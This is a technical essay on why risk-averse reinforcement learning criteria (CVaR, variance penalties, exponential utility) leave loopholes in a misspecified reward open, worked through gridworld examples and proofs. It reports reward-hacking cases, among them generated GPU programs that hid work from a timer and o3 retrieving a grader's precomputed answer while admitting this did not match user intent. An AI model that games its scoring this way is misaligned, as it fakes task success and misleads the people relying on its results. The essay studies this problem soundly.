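# Why risk aversion over stochastic outcomes does not protect against a misspecified reward

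## Two kinds of caution: about what will happen and about what was wanted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number calculated from what the agent does, using a formula that somebody has to supply. Standard methods maximise the average reward. Risk-averse methods accept a lower average in exchange for fewer bad results, and engineers use them where a bad result can do serious harm, as in driving or medicine. Whether these methods also protect against a mistake in the formula is a separate question.

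*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes such a mistake. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and penalises driving on grass. She doesn't think of lava. When the robot is deployed where lava lies across the shortest route, it drives into the lava because the reward doesn't penalise it.

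Suppose Alice had also made the robot cautious, either about the chance that its wheels slip on the way or about the chance that she left something out. A robot that is cautious only about its wheels may well plan to drive into the lava, as long as its wheels are unlikely to slip on the way.

### Rewards, returns and loopholes

The usual mathematical model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (which square of the map the robot occupies), actions (drive north, south, east or west), transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. On slippery ground, for example, "drive north" might move the robot north nine times in ten and into a ditch one time in ten. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action,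 not on how the robot got there. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One complete run of a policy is an episode, the sequence of states in it is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along the trajectory is the return. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them, which matters little when episodes are short.) Because wheels slip, the same policy can produce different trajectories on different days. The return is therefore a random variable whose distribution depends on the policy, and the standard objective is its mean.

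The true reward is the function that expresses what Alice wants: reach the target quickly, keep off the grass, and stay out of the lava. The robot never observes it and instead has the proxy reward, the function that Alice wrote down (in other systems, a function that a model learned from human judgements). On maps with only grass and dirt, both rewards lead to the same routes, so Alice finds nothing wrong in her tests. On a map with lava, they lead to different routes.

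A loophole is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. The drive through the lava is a loophole in this sense, although the word suggests cheating. Some authors call harm that results from something the proxy omits a "negative side effect" and use "reward hacking" for exploiting something the proxy rewards, but both fit the definition used here.

Loopholes turn up in working systems too, and a wrong proxy is the normal case. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a language model learned to write programs for graphics chips, with measured speed as the reward. The timer covered only one queue of work on the chip, and 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) put work on other queues, for an apparent 18-fold speedup. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for the same kind of program, still found work hidden from the timer this way in 2.5% of submissions, and its checks rejected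 14.5% for exploits of any kind. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and wrote that most experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

### Three ways of being averse to chance

Outcome risk, which textbooks also call aleatoric risk, is the spread in return caused by chance in the environment when the reward function is held fixed, whether that function is right or wrong. An agent is averse to outcome risk if it accepts a lower mean return in exchange for less spread. Researchers formalize this preference in three standard ways, and one small lottery is enough to compare them.

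A robot can take a shortcut across ice or a road around it. On the shortcut, it has a 90% chance of getting across, for a return of 10, and a 10% chance of sliding into a ditch, for a return of 0. The road always gives a return of 7. The shortcut's mean return is 9, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the shortcut.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages only the bad outcomes. CVaR at level a is the mean of the worst fraction a of them. At a = 20%, the shortcut's worst fifth consists of the 10% of cases that end in the ditch and another 10% in which the robot gets across, so the CVaR is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 5. The road keeps its 7 and wins. The level works as a dial. As *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) sets out, level 100% gives back the plain mean and level 0 gives the worst possible outcome. (Papers that count costs instead of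 rewards average the opposite tail, and some write 0.95 for the worst 5%.)

CVaR can be applied to whole episodes or separately at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely outcomes, leading to four equally likely final costs. The worst half of the runs cost 2 and 4, so the CVaR at 50% over whole episodes is 3. Applying the same CVaR separately at each step gives 4, because that calculation assumes bad luck twice in a row. The step-by-step version can be far more conservative, and it is harder to interpret than the whole-episode version, which is the average cost of the worst runs.

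A variance penalty subtracts a constant c times the variance from the mean return. For the shortcut, the variance is 0.9 × (10 − 9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 9)² = 9. With c = 0.5, the shortcut scores 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and the road, which has no variance, scores 7. Variance counts good surprises along with bad ones, so, as Rigter points out, improving the outcomes can lower the score. If the return for getting across the shortcut doubles from 10 to 20 and the return for the ditch stays at 0, the mean rises to 18, the variance rises to 36, and the score falls from 4.5 to 0. The robot would get the same score by starting in the ditch and staying there. Practitioners in manufacturing still like the variance penalty, according to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), because it corresponds directly to the process variability that they already measure.

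Expected concave utility passes each return through a curve that rises more and more slowly, and averages the results. A common choice is the exponential curve u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), where a larger k means a sharper bend and more aversion. To put the answer back on the scale of returns, one computes the certainty equivalent, the sure return that would be exactly as good as the lottery:

certainty equivalent = −(1/k) × ln E[e^(−kX)]

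Here X is the random return and E stands for the mean. With k = 0.5, the mean of e^(−0.5X) for the shortcut is 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.106, and the certainty equivalent is about 4.49. With k = 0.1 it is about 8.41, so a mildly risk-averse agent still takes the shortcut across the ice.

| Criterion | Shortcut over ice | Road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean return | 9 | 7 |
| CVaR at 20% | 5 | 7 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 4.5 | 7 |
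| Certainty equivalent, k = 0.1 | 8.41 | 7 |
| Certainty equivalent, k = 0.5 | 4.49 | 7 |

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential form approximates a variance penalty when k is small, with a certainty equivalent of roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance. At k = 0.1 the approximation gives 8.55, close to the exact 8.41. At k = 0.5 it gives 6.75, but the exact value is 4.49, so about half of the reduction from the mean of 9 comes from features of the distribution other than its variance.

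Concave utility has also entered AI policy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) is a proposal to train AI systems to have roughly this exponential utility over resources such as money. With k = 0.01 per dollar, $40 for sure has a utility of 0.330, and an even chance of $100 or nothing has 0.316, so the system takes the $40. (The curve there bends over the agent's wealth, and not over the return under a designer's reward function.)

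These criteria work for their intended purpose. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, computed the best plan on an 8-by-8 grid with six targets, most of them coin flips between two payoffs. With ordinary discounting, an agent that maximises the mean heads for the target that pays 70 or 0. With exponential utility, the agent chooses a target that pays 40 or 10 when k = 0.5, and a guaranteed 20 when k = 1.5. The choice becomes safer as risk aversion increases. But every payoff in that calculation comes from the reward function, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the reward function is wrong.

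### A test for telling them apart

In another version of the example, the shortcut has no ice but crosses a kind of ground that Alice never mentioned, and the robot gets over it every time. This robot does not take Alice's formula as final. It gives 90% probability to a true reward under which the crossing is worth 10, and 10% to one under which it is worth 0. The mean, the variance and the CVaR at 20% are the same as in the ice case, at 9, 9 and 5. But the spread now comes from reward uncertainty, the agent's doubt about which reward function is the true one.

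The two cases differ in whether the spread in returns would remain if the agent knew exactly what the designer wanted. If the robot on the ice knew exactly what Alice wanted, the ice would be just as slippery, and the return would still be 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. With the same knowledge, the robot on the unfamiliar ground would know whether the crossing was worth 10 or 0, so there would be no spread.

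Repeating the trip shows the same difference. In a thousand trips across the ice, about a hundred end in the ditch and the average return settles near 9. If the unfamiliar ground turns out to be lava, all thousand trips go wrong, so averaging over them does not reduce the loss.

The better-known division of uncertainty runs along a slightly different line. Aleatoric uncertainty, in Rigter's account, stems from the inherent variability of random events, and epistemic uncertainty stems from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Reward uncertainty is epistemic. But so is ignorance of how slippery the ice is, and that ignorance survives the test, since Alice's wishes carry no information about ice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw a more useful line. Empirical uncertainty is missing knowledge of how the world behaves. Specification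 uncertainty is what remains when a person could in principle write something out in full but has not yet put in the time and effort. In their model, uncertainty about the true reward is entirely specification uncertainty. (Their probabilities describe the designer's uncertainty and not the agent's, but the division carries over.)

"Knew" in the test must also mean that the knowledge enters the objective by which the agent chooses, not just that the agent can recite it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program and instead retrieved the answer that the grading code had already computed. When the testers asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The episode is indirect evidence about training, because METR's scores were not the reward that trained o3,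 but it does show that a model can describe what people want quite accurately while pursuing a high score instead.

There are two corresponding kinds of aversion. An agent with outcome risk aversion prefers less spread in the return under a single reward function. An agent with reward-uncertainty aversion prefers policies that do acceptably under every reward function it still finds plausible. The robot on the unfamiliar ground shows reward-uncertainty aversion if it goes around by the road, where the return is 7 whichever reward function is true.

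### One word for both

Researchers use "risk" for either kind of spread. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the likelihood and size of harm from inherent uncertainty in the environment, which is outcome risk. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) calls a robot risk-averse when it avoids terrain whose reward is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use "risk-averse" to describe planning against the worst of several candidate rewards. The work they cite on risk aversion includes two sources from finance, Markowitz on investment portfolios and Rockafellar and Uryasev on optimising CVaR.

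The two kinds of caution are easy to confuse because the same formula can express both. CVaR averages the worst values in a probability distribution over numbers, wherever that distribution came from. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities, and Rigter proposes a single CVaR objective that covers both chance and uncertainty about which MDP the agent is in. A designer could also apply it to a posterior over rewards, which is a probability distribution over candidate true rewards given the agent's evidence. So a reader who knows that an agent maximises CVaR still needs to know what the distribution ranges over before concluding anything about how the agent will treat lava.

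### The claim in two strengths

People who warn against relying on risk-averse agents usually have one of two claims in mind, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The weak form holds that if an agent applies outcome risk aversion to its returns under one fixed but wrong reward, the loopholes in that reward remain. CVaR, a variance penalty and a concave utility all change how much spread in the proxy return the agent tolerates, but none of them adds information about what the designer left out. Some versions also hold that risk aversion can make a loophole more attractive, for instance when the loophole yields the same return every time and the intended task sometimes fails.

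The strong form is that only reward uncertainty makes an agent avoid states the designer did not foresee. This rules out every other source of such caution, so it is much easier to refute than the weak form. One agent that is certain of its fixed reward and still avoids unforeseen states for some systematic reason would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

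## The argument, premise by premise

The weak form of the argument has four premises. In them, an honest policy does the task as the designer wanted, and a policy's score is the number the agent maximises, which may be the CVaR of the proxy return, its mean minus a variance penalty, or its expected utility.

1. The score of a policy depends only on the probability distribution of its proxy return.
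2. Of two policies whose proxy returns are certain, the one with the higher return has the higher score.
3. A policy with an uncertain proxy return scores no higher than a policy that pays the same mean for certain.
4. There is a loophole that pays a certain proxy return, and this return is at least as high as the mean proxy return of any honest policy.

The loophole therefore scores at least as high as every honest policy. An honest policy scores no higher than a guaranteed reward equal to its mean reward (premise 3), and the loophole guarantees at least that much (premises 2 and 4).

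Under Premise 1, two policies with the same distribution of proxy return get the same score, even if one reaches the target by road and the other drives through lava. The true reward does not affect that distribution, so it does not affect the score. Premises 1 to 3 are mathematical facts, proved below. Whether Premise 4 is true depends on the environment and the mistake in the reward. It can be false, for instance, when the loophole often fails to produce proxy reward.

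### When nothing is left to chance

Suppose first that neither the environment nor the policy involves any chance. Each policy then produces a single trajectory with a single return g. The worst fifth of a return that is always g averages g, the variance is zero, and the expected utility is just the utility of g:

CVaR = g

mean − c × variance = g − c × 0 = g

expected utility = u(g)

CVaR and the variance-penalized objective therefore both equal the return, whatever the level a or the constant c. The utility curve is increasing, so it changes the numbers but not their order. So a risk-averse agent ranks deterministic policies the same way a risk-neutral agent does. If driving through the lava has a proxy return of 10 and taking the road has 7, the robot drives through the lava whether the CVaR level is 1% or 100%.

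Randomising, for example by tossing a coin between the lava and the road, does not help the agent either. Every trajectory a randomised policy can produce in this environment is also the trajectory of some deterministic policy (which may act differently at different times). The randomised policy's return therefore never exceeds the best deterministic return, and neither does its mean, its CVaR or its mean minus a variance penalty. Its expected utility never exceeds the utility of that best return. Risk-averse agents penalise randomised policies for the spread of their returns, but this does not change which policy ranks highest.

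When the environment does involve chance, the proof for CVaR needs a different formula. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write CVaR as a maximum over a threshold z:

CVaR_a(X) = max over z of { z − (1/a) × E[max(z − X, 0)] }

The expression in braces is the threshold z minus 1/a times the average shortfall below z. For a fixed z, it is an average over outcomes, so its value for a coin toss between two policies is the average of its values for the two. But the coin toss must use the same z for both policies, while the CVaR of each policy on its own uses whichever z maximizes the expression for that policy. The CVaR of the coin toss is therefore at most the average of the two CVaRs, and so at most the higher one.

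In the earlier example, the icy shortcut has a CVaR of 5 at the 20% level and the road has a CVaR of 7. A fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of 5.25, which is less than their average of 6 and less than the 7 the robot gets by taking the road.

Following a policy that randomises at every step is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random before the start. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal for CVaR over a fixed number of steps, although it may have to depend on what has happened so far. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) plan with a state that includes a running total of the reward, which is all the memory such a policy needs.

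Mixing policies does not raise a variance-penalised score or an expected utility either. The variance of a mixture is at least the average of the policies' variances, and its expected utility is exactly the average of theirs. In *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* (2019), Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann show that under some other risk measures, such as a penalty on the mean semideviation (which counts only deviations on the bad side), a random decision can beat every deterministic one. Even with such a penalty, randomising would not improve on the robot's best deterministic policy in an environment without chance, because no mixture there has a mean above the best deterministic return.

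### A certain loophole and an uncertain task

In most applications the honest task can fail, and its proxy return then has some spread. Premise 3 is that this spread never helps. For CVaR, it holds because the average of the worst outcomes cannot exceed the average of all of them. For a variance penalty, it holds because variance is never negative. For concave utility, it is Jensen's inequality: averaging the heights of a concave curve at several points gives at most its height at the average point. Put together with premises 2 and 4, this gives

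score(honest policy) ≤ score(its mean, for certain) ≤ score(loophole).

The left-hand inequality is strict if the honest return varies and the agent is risk-averse (a below 100%, c above zero, or a strictly concave utility). If the loophole always returns exactly the honest policy's mean, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, but a risk-averse agent strictly prefers the loophole.

Risk aversion can also make an agent prefer a loophole with a lower mean proxy return than the honest task. Suppose the honest task has the same proxy returns as the icy shortcut, and the loophole always returns 7, like the road. The risk-neutral agent still does the honest task, but the agents that preferred the road (CVaR at 20%, a variance constant of 0.5, or exponential utility with k = 0.5) now take the loophole.

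So premise 4 is stronger than it needs to be for any one of these agents to take the loophole. It is the condition under which every risk-averse agent takes it, however mild the agent's aversion. Whether real loopholes meet this condition depends on how reliable they are. The programs in *CUDA-L1* that hid their work from the timer could presumably do so on every run, whereas an attempt to write a legitimately faster program may produce one that is slow or wrong.

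### Loopholes that are themselves uncertain

The argument does not require a loophole's return to be guaranteed. The general condition is second-order stochastic dominance. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (Guan, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives the standard definition, under which a return X dominates a return Y if every agent with an increasing concave utility function u likes X at least as much as Y, that is, if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every such u.

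The same condition applies to CVaR. X dominates Y exactly when the CVaR of X is at least that of Y at every level a. Guan and colleagues state this for losses, under the name expected shortfall, so the signs have to be reversed. If a loophole's proxy return dominates that of an honest policy, no CVaR level and no concave utility will make the agent prefer the honest policy. Otherwise, at least one level and at least one utility will. So for these two criteria, the weak form holds for every level or utility the designer could choose exactly when the loophole's proxy return dominates.

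A certain return dominates an uncertain one exactly when it is at least as high as the uncertain return's mean, which is premise 4 again. A loophole with an uncertain return can also dominate. Suppose the honest task pays 10 or 0 as before, and the loophole pays 9 or 11 with equal probability. The loophole pays less than a successful honest run half the time, but its CVaR is higher at every level. The loophole's CVaR is 9 at levels up to 50% and 11 − 1/a at any higher level a, while the honest task's CVaR is 0 up to the 10% level and 10 − 1/a above it.

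Guan and colleagues also give a more concrete test for dominance, which they credit to Strassen and to Rothschild and Stiglitz. X dominates Y if and only if Y has the same distribution as X plus a disturbance whose mean is zero or negative whatever value X takes. The loophole therefore dominates an honest policy if the honest policy's proxy return is distributed like the loophole's with noise added and perhaps some amount subtracted. Guan and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. The disturbance may have a positive mean at some values of X, as long as, for every threshold, its mean over the cases where X is at or below that threshold is zero or negative. If both returns are normally distributed, X dominates Y when its mean is at least as high as Y's and its variance is no larger.

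Variance penalties do not always respect dominance. In the earlier example, doubling the payoff for crossing the icy shortcut produces a return that dominates the original, yet it lowers the variance-penalised score. If the loophole had the doubled return and the honest task had the original, the agent would stay with the honest policy.

This is hardly a protection, since the agent would also reject the better return if it came from the honest policy. The agent does this because its risk measure violates monotonicity, the rule that a return at least as good in every case must score at least as high. Rigter lists monotonicity among the four axioms of a coherent risk measure, all of which CVaR satisfies. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) points out that no measure without monotonicity can be consistent with second-order dominance.

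The exception is limited. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the result that a variance penalty is monotone among returns that never exceed their own mean by more than 1/(2c). When two returns have the same mean, the dominating one has equal or smaller variance, so the penalty agrees with the other criteria. By the proof above, a loophole that meets premise 4 and whose return is certain always wins under a variance penalty.

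### The objection that CVaR protects against wrong models

There is a well-known result that seems to contradict all this. It starts from the dual form of CVaR, which is a minimum over weights:

CVaR_a(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], where E[ξ] = 1 and 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/a

Here ξ is a weight that multiplies each trajectory's probability. One can picture an adversary who chooses the weights to make the mean return as low as possible. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and no trajectory may become more than 1/a times as likely as before, which is five times at a = 20%. On the icy shortcut, the adversary raises the chance of the ditch from 10% to 50% and lowers the chance of getting across to 50%, so the mean return falls from 9 to 5, which is the CVaR.

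*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to the individual steps of an MDP. An adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, but the product of the factors along any trajectory cannot exceed 1/a. If that limit is 5, an adversary who makes a first slip five times as likely cannot also make a second slip in the same run more likely. Chow and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost this adversary can cause.

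The proof begins by multiplying the factors along a trajectory into a single weight. This weight lies between 0 and 1/a, and it averages one because the changed probabilities still sum to one. The adversary's problem is therefore the dual form again, with the signs reversed for costs. Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the time and the two neighbouring states, but Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the adversary must in general be able to react to the whole path so far to turn every permitted set of trajectory weights back into step-by-step probabilities.

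The equality holds for any fixed policy. Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm around it, but Hau and colleagues found an MDP in which the algorithm does not recover the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the failure to step-by-step weights that do not combine into one consistent set of trajectory weights. This is a problem with computing good policies and does not change what CVaR means.

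Chow and colleagues conclude that CVaR protects against errors in the model as well as against chance, and they tested this in a simulation. A vehicle had to cross a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. Each move also had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring cell instead. Using the original map, they computed a risk-neutral policy, which minimises the mean penalty, and a policy that minimises CVaR at 11%. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted by one cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average penalty was only slightly higher, at 18.9 compared with 18.1.

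The theorem doesn't support the objection that a wrong reward is just one more error in the model, which CVaR should protect against like any other. First, the adversary can only change the weights of trajectories that are already possible in the model, as Grand-Clément and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* both note, because multiplying a probability of zero by five still gives zero. If the robot crosses the lava safely every time in the model, there is only one outcome, its weight has to be one, and the adversary can change nothing at any level a. Second, every trajectory keeps its proxy return. The adversary could make the robot drive through lava five times as often without lowering its expected return, because the proxy reward counts lava as ordinary ground.

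The experiment is harder to dismiss than the theorem, because its altered maps included errors in the costs. Where an obstacle had moved onto open ground, a cell that cost 1 in the plan cost 40 in the test. The theorem doesn't cover this error, since under its adversary that cell would still cost 1. The CVaR policy most likely did well because random moves had made every route near an obstacle risky in the original model. The policy therefore kept its distance from obstacles, and shifting an obstacle by one cell rarely put it in the policy's path.

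This kind of protection works only if the danger missing from the reward lies next to one that the reward penalises. If the cost function had omitted the obstacles altogether, it would not have led either policy to keep away from them.

The other two criteria also have dual forms. Grand-Clément gives the one for exponential utility, whose adversary may change the weights of possible trajectories without any cap but pays a charge that grows with the size of the change. (The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, divided by k.) Wang and colleagues give the one for the variance penalty, where the charge is the variance of the weights divided by 4c. On the icy shortcut, the adversaries do the following:

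| Criterion | Chance of the ditch after reweighting | Mean return after reweighting | Charge | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR at 20% | 50% | 5 | none | 5 |
| Exponential utility, k = 0.5 | 94% | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Variance penalty, c = 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

All three rows use the original model's trajectories and proxy returns. The variance penalty is unusual in that its weights can be negative. Any outcome more than 1/(2c) above the mean gets a negative weight, so the agent treats further improvement there as a loss. This is why doubling the payoff on the icy shortcut lowered the score.

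Grand-Clément's general theorem extends the point to every coherent risk measure. Each such measure scores a return by its lowest mean over some set of probability distributions on trajectories, so a return that is the same on every trajectory is its own score. If the set includes the original distribution, the score never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the argument from the four premises applies in full.

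### The reward errors that CVaR does cover

CVaR does protect against some mistakes in the reward, and the dual form shows which. The step that follows is a derivation from that form, not a result that Chow and colleagues or Grand-Clément state. In E[ξX], the weight ξ multiplies the probability of a trajectory. But the product is the same if the probabilities stay as they are and ξ multiplies the return instead. CVaR at level a is therefore also the lowest possible mean of a corrected return

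X′ = ξX, where E[ξ] = 1 and 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/a.

Suppose each trajectory's true return is its proxy return multiplied by some factor between 0 and 1/a, and the factors average one over the policy's trajectories. Then the policy's mean true return is at least the CVaR of its proxy return at level a. On the icy shortcut at a = 20%, the worst case multiplies the return for getting across by 5/9 and the return for the ditch by 5. Getting across is then worth 5.56 instead of 10, the ditch is still worth 0, and the mean is 5. So Alice could have overvalued a successful crossing by as much as 80%, and the CVaR of 5 would still be a correct lower bound.

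(Where the zero point of the return lies makes a difference to which errors these are. CVaR moves one for one with any constant added to the return, so the same derivation works if the factors multiply the distance from some baseline b instead of the distance from zero. That gives a different set of errors for each b, all with the same lowest mean.)

The most restrictive condition on this class is that the factors average one. If the proxy reward overvalues some trajectories of a policy, it has to undervalue others of the same policy. Errors of this kind might come from a noisy measurement of performance that is right on average. The adversary also picks the factors separately for each policy, and they need not come from any single alternative reward function. Maximising CVaR is therefore not the same as doing acceptably under every reward function the agent finds plausible.

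If a loophole has the same proxy return ℓ on every run, its corrected mean is E[ξℓ] = ℓ × E[ξ] = ℓ. No error in the class lowers the loophole's value, so its CVaR stays at ℓ even at level 0. Suppose the drive through the lava has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of −100. The factor that corrects it is −10 on every run, which is below the permitted minimum of zero and gives an average of −10 instead of the required one. Moving the baseline b can bring the individual factors within their limit, but it can't satisfy the requirement on their average, because a return that is the same on every run keeps its mean for every b.

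## Three gridworlds with one fixed, wrong reward

Outcome risk aversion can leave a loophole's appeal unchanged, increase it, or decrease it, depending on whether the honest task or the loophole has the uncertain return. The three small gridworlds below are constructed examples, one for each case. In all of them, Alice's robot treats the proxy reward as correct. The true value in the table is the mean true return.

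| Gridworld | Policy | Proxy mean | Proxy variance | CVaR at 20% | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava grid | Straight through the lava | 6 | 0 | 6 | −14 |
| Lava grid | Detour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ice grid | Honest route over the ice | 16 | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| Ice grid | Loophole | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gamble grid | Honest route | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gamble grid | Loophole | 15 | 225 | 0 | 0 |

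### The lava grid: caution has no effect

The lava grid has three rows and five columns. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, and the target is in the bottom right corner, four moves away. Lava fills the two lower squares of the middle column. The proxy reward gives 10 for reaching the target, subtracts 1 for every move, and has no term for lava.

Driving straight ahead takes four moves and returns 10 − 4 = 6. To avoid the lava, the robot has to go up two squares, across four and down two, which takes eight moves and returns 2. The true reward also subtracts 20 for crossing the lava, so the true return is −14 for the straight route and 2 for the detour.

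Nothing here is left to chance, so every outcome-risk-averse agent crosses the lava, just as a risk-neutral one does.

Adding ordinary randomness makes the lava route slightly more attractive. Suppose one move in ten fails, so that the robot stays where it is and still loses 1 point. The detour needs twice as many successful moves, so it has more chances to fail. The lava route's lead grows from 4 to 4.44 in the mean, to 4.69 with a variance penalty of c = 0.5, and to 4.97 in CVaR at 20%.

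*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses a gridworld whose reward does include the lava. The agent received 3 for leaving the grid on the right, −2 for quitting on the left and −15 for falling into lava at the bottom. Each move could knock the agent downwards, and moves to the right did so twice as often. With CVaR at 18%, an agent that applied this risk measure at each step quit at the start, while one that applied it to the whole episode headed for the goal.

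Without the −15 in that reward, a fall scores 0, which is better than quitting. An agent at any CVaR level then heads right, no matter how often it falls.

### The ice grid: caution does harm

In the ice grid, the target lies across a frozen pond. The robot gets across with probability 0.8, for a return of 20, and otherwise slides into a ditch, for a return of 0. Moves have zero reward here, to keep the numbers simple. Alice forgot to remove a test square on the near shore. Entering it gives a reward of 12 and ends the episode, but achieves nothing she wants.

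The crossing has a mean of 0.8 × 20 = 16 and a variance of 0.8 × 4² + 0.2 × 16² = 64. A risk-neutral robot therefore crosses the ice, and Alice gets what she wanted four times in five.

A robot that maximises CVaR at 20% looks only at the worst fifth of the outcomes, which are exactly the falls into the ditch. The crossing scores 0 and the test square 12, so the robot takes the loophole. For levels a of at least 20%, the crossing's score is

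CVaR_a = 20 − 4/a,

which equals 12 at a = 50%. The robot therefore takes the loophole at every level below 50%. With a variance penalty, the crossing scores 16 − 64c, which is less than 12 once c exceeds 1/16. With exponential utility, the switch comes at k ≈ 0.095.

The loophole doesn't have to pay anything like 12. Suppose the honest route pays H with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the loophole always pays some smaller amount ℓ, which is also below the honest mean pH. The CVaR agent prefers the loophole at every level below

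H × (1 − p) / (H − ℓ).

With ℓ = 15, this threshold is 80%. With ℓ = 1, it is still 21%, so at the 20% level a test square worth one point is enough to keep the robot off the ice.

The robot can make the wrong choice even when Alice is exactly as cautious about chance as it is. At the 40% level, the crossing has a true CVaR of 10 and the test square has a true CVaR of 0, but the robot takes the test square because it is worth 12 under the proxy reward. At the 20% level, both have a true CVaR of 0, so an equally cautious Alice loses nothing by that standard, and one could reasonably argue that the robot was right to decline the risky crossing on her behalf.

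### The gamble grid: caution helps by accident

In the gamble grid, the randomness is in the loophole instead of the honest route. The honest route always gives a reward of 12. The loophole is a faulty sensor that the robot can bump. Half the time, the sensor registers a completed job and the robot gets a reward of 30. Otherwise, it registers nothing. Bumping the sensor has a true value of 0.

The loophole's mean is 15, so the risk-neutral robot exploits it. The loophole's CVaR at 20% is 0, so the cautious robot takes the honest route. It would make the same choice at any CVaR level below 83%, with any variance penalty above 1/75, or with exponential utility for k above about 0.027.

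This is good for Alice, but the robot's choice did not depend on what she wanted. If the sure 12 came from the faulty sensor and the gamble were the honest job, the robot would still choose the sure 12.

### What repetition does to the gamble

The protection in the gamble grid also depends on how often the robot plays. Suppose an episode consists of n independent rounds, and the robot maximises the CVaR of its total return. Means and variances both add up over the rounds, so the loophole's total return has a mean of 15n but a standard deviation of only 15√n. After a hundred rounds, the mean is a hundred times as large as after one, while the standard deviation is only ten times as large.

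For a normal distribution, the worst fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. So the CVaR at 20% of exploiting in every round is about

15n − 1.4 × 15√n = 15n − 21√n,

and honesty in every round returns 12n. Exploitation wins when 3n > 21√n, which means √n > 7, or n > 49. The CVaR column below comes from the exact distribution of coin flips, without the normal approximation.

| Rounds | Loophole: mean | Loophole: standard deviation | Loophole: CVaR at 20% | Honest total |
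| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 150 | 47.4 | 84.3 | 120 |
| 49 | 735 | 105 | 587.8 | 588 |
| 50 | 750 | 106.1 | 602.4 | 600 |
| 100 | 1500 | 150 | 1290.5 | 1200 |

Perhaps a cautious robot would at least compromise and exploit only in some of the rounds. Suppose it decides in advance to exploit in m rounds and be honest in the rest. Its score is then about

12n + 3m − 21√m.

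This score falls as m grows from 0 to about 12 and then rises, because the first few exploits add a lot of spread and each further one adds less. The best m is therefore either 0 or n.

A robot that can react to its running total has more options, and these make things worse for Alice. With 30 rounds, honesty returns 360 and exploiting in every round has a CVaR of about 335, so the robot prefers honesty to constant exploitation. But it could also exploit until it is at least 18 points ahead of what honesty would have earned, and then switch to honesty. About 95% of such runs end at least 18 points ahead, and the plan's CVaR is 362, so the robot prefers it to honesty throughout. In half of the runs the robot exploits only once, because the first attempt succeeds. Still, it exploits the loophole at the start of every run, whereas a robot limited to fixed plans would be honest for all 30 rounds.

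This all assumes the rounds are independent. If every pair of rounds has correlation ρ, the spread per round levels off at about 15√ρ. As long as the total is still roughly normal, the loophole then overtakes honesty in the long run only if 21√ρ < 3, or ρ is below about 2%. A sensor that is either faulty all day or working all day could therefore keep a CVaR agent honest for any number of rounds.

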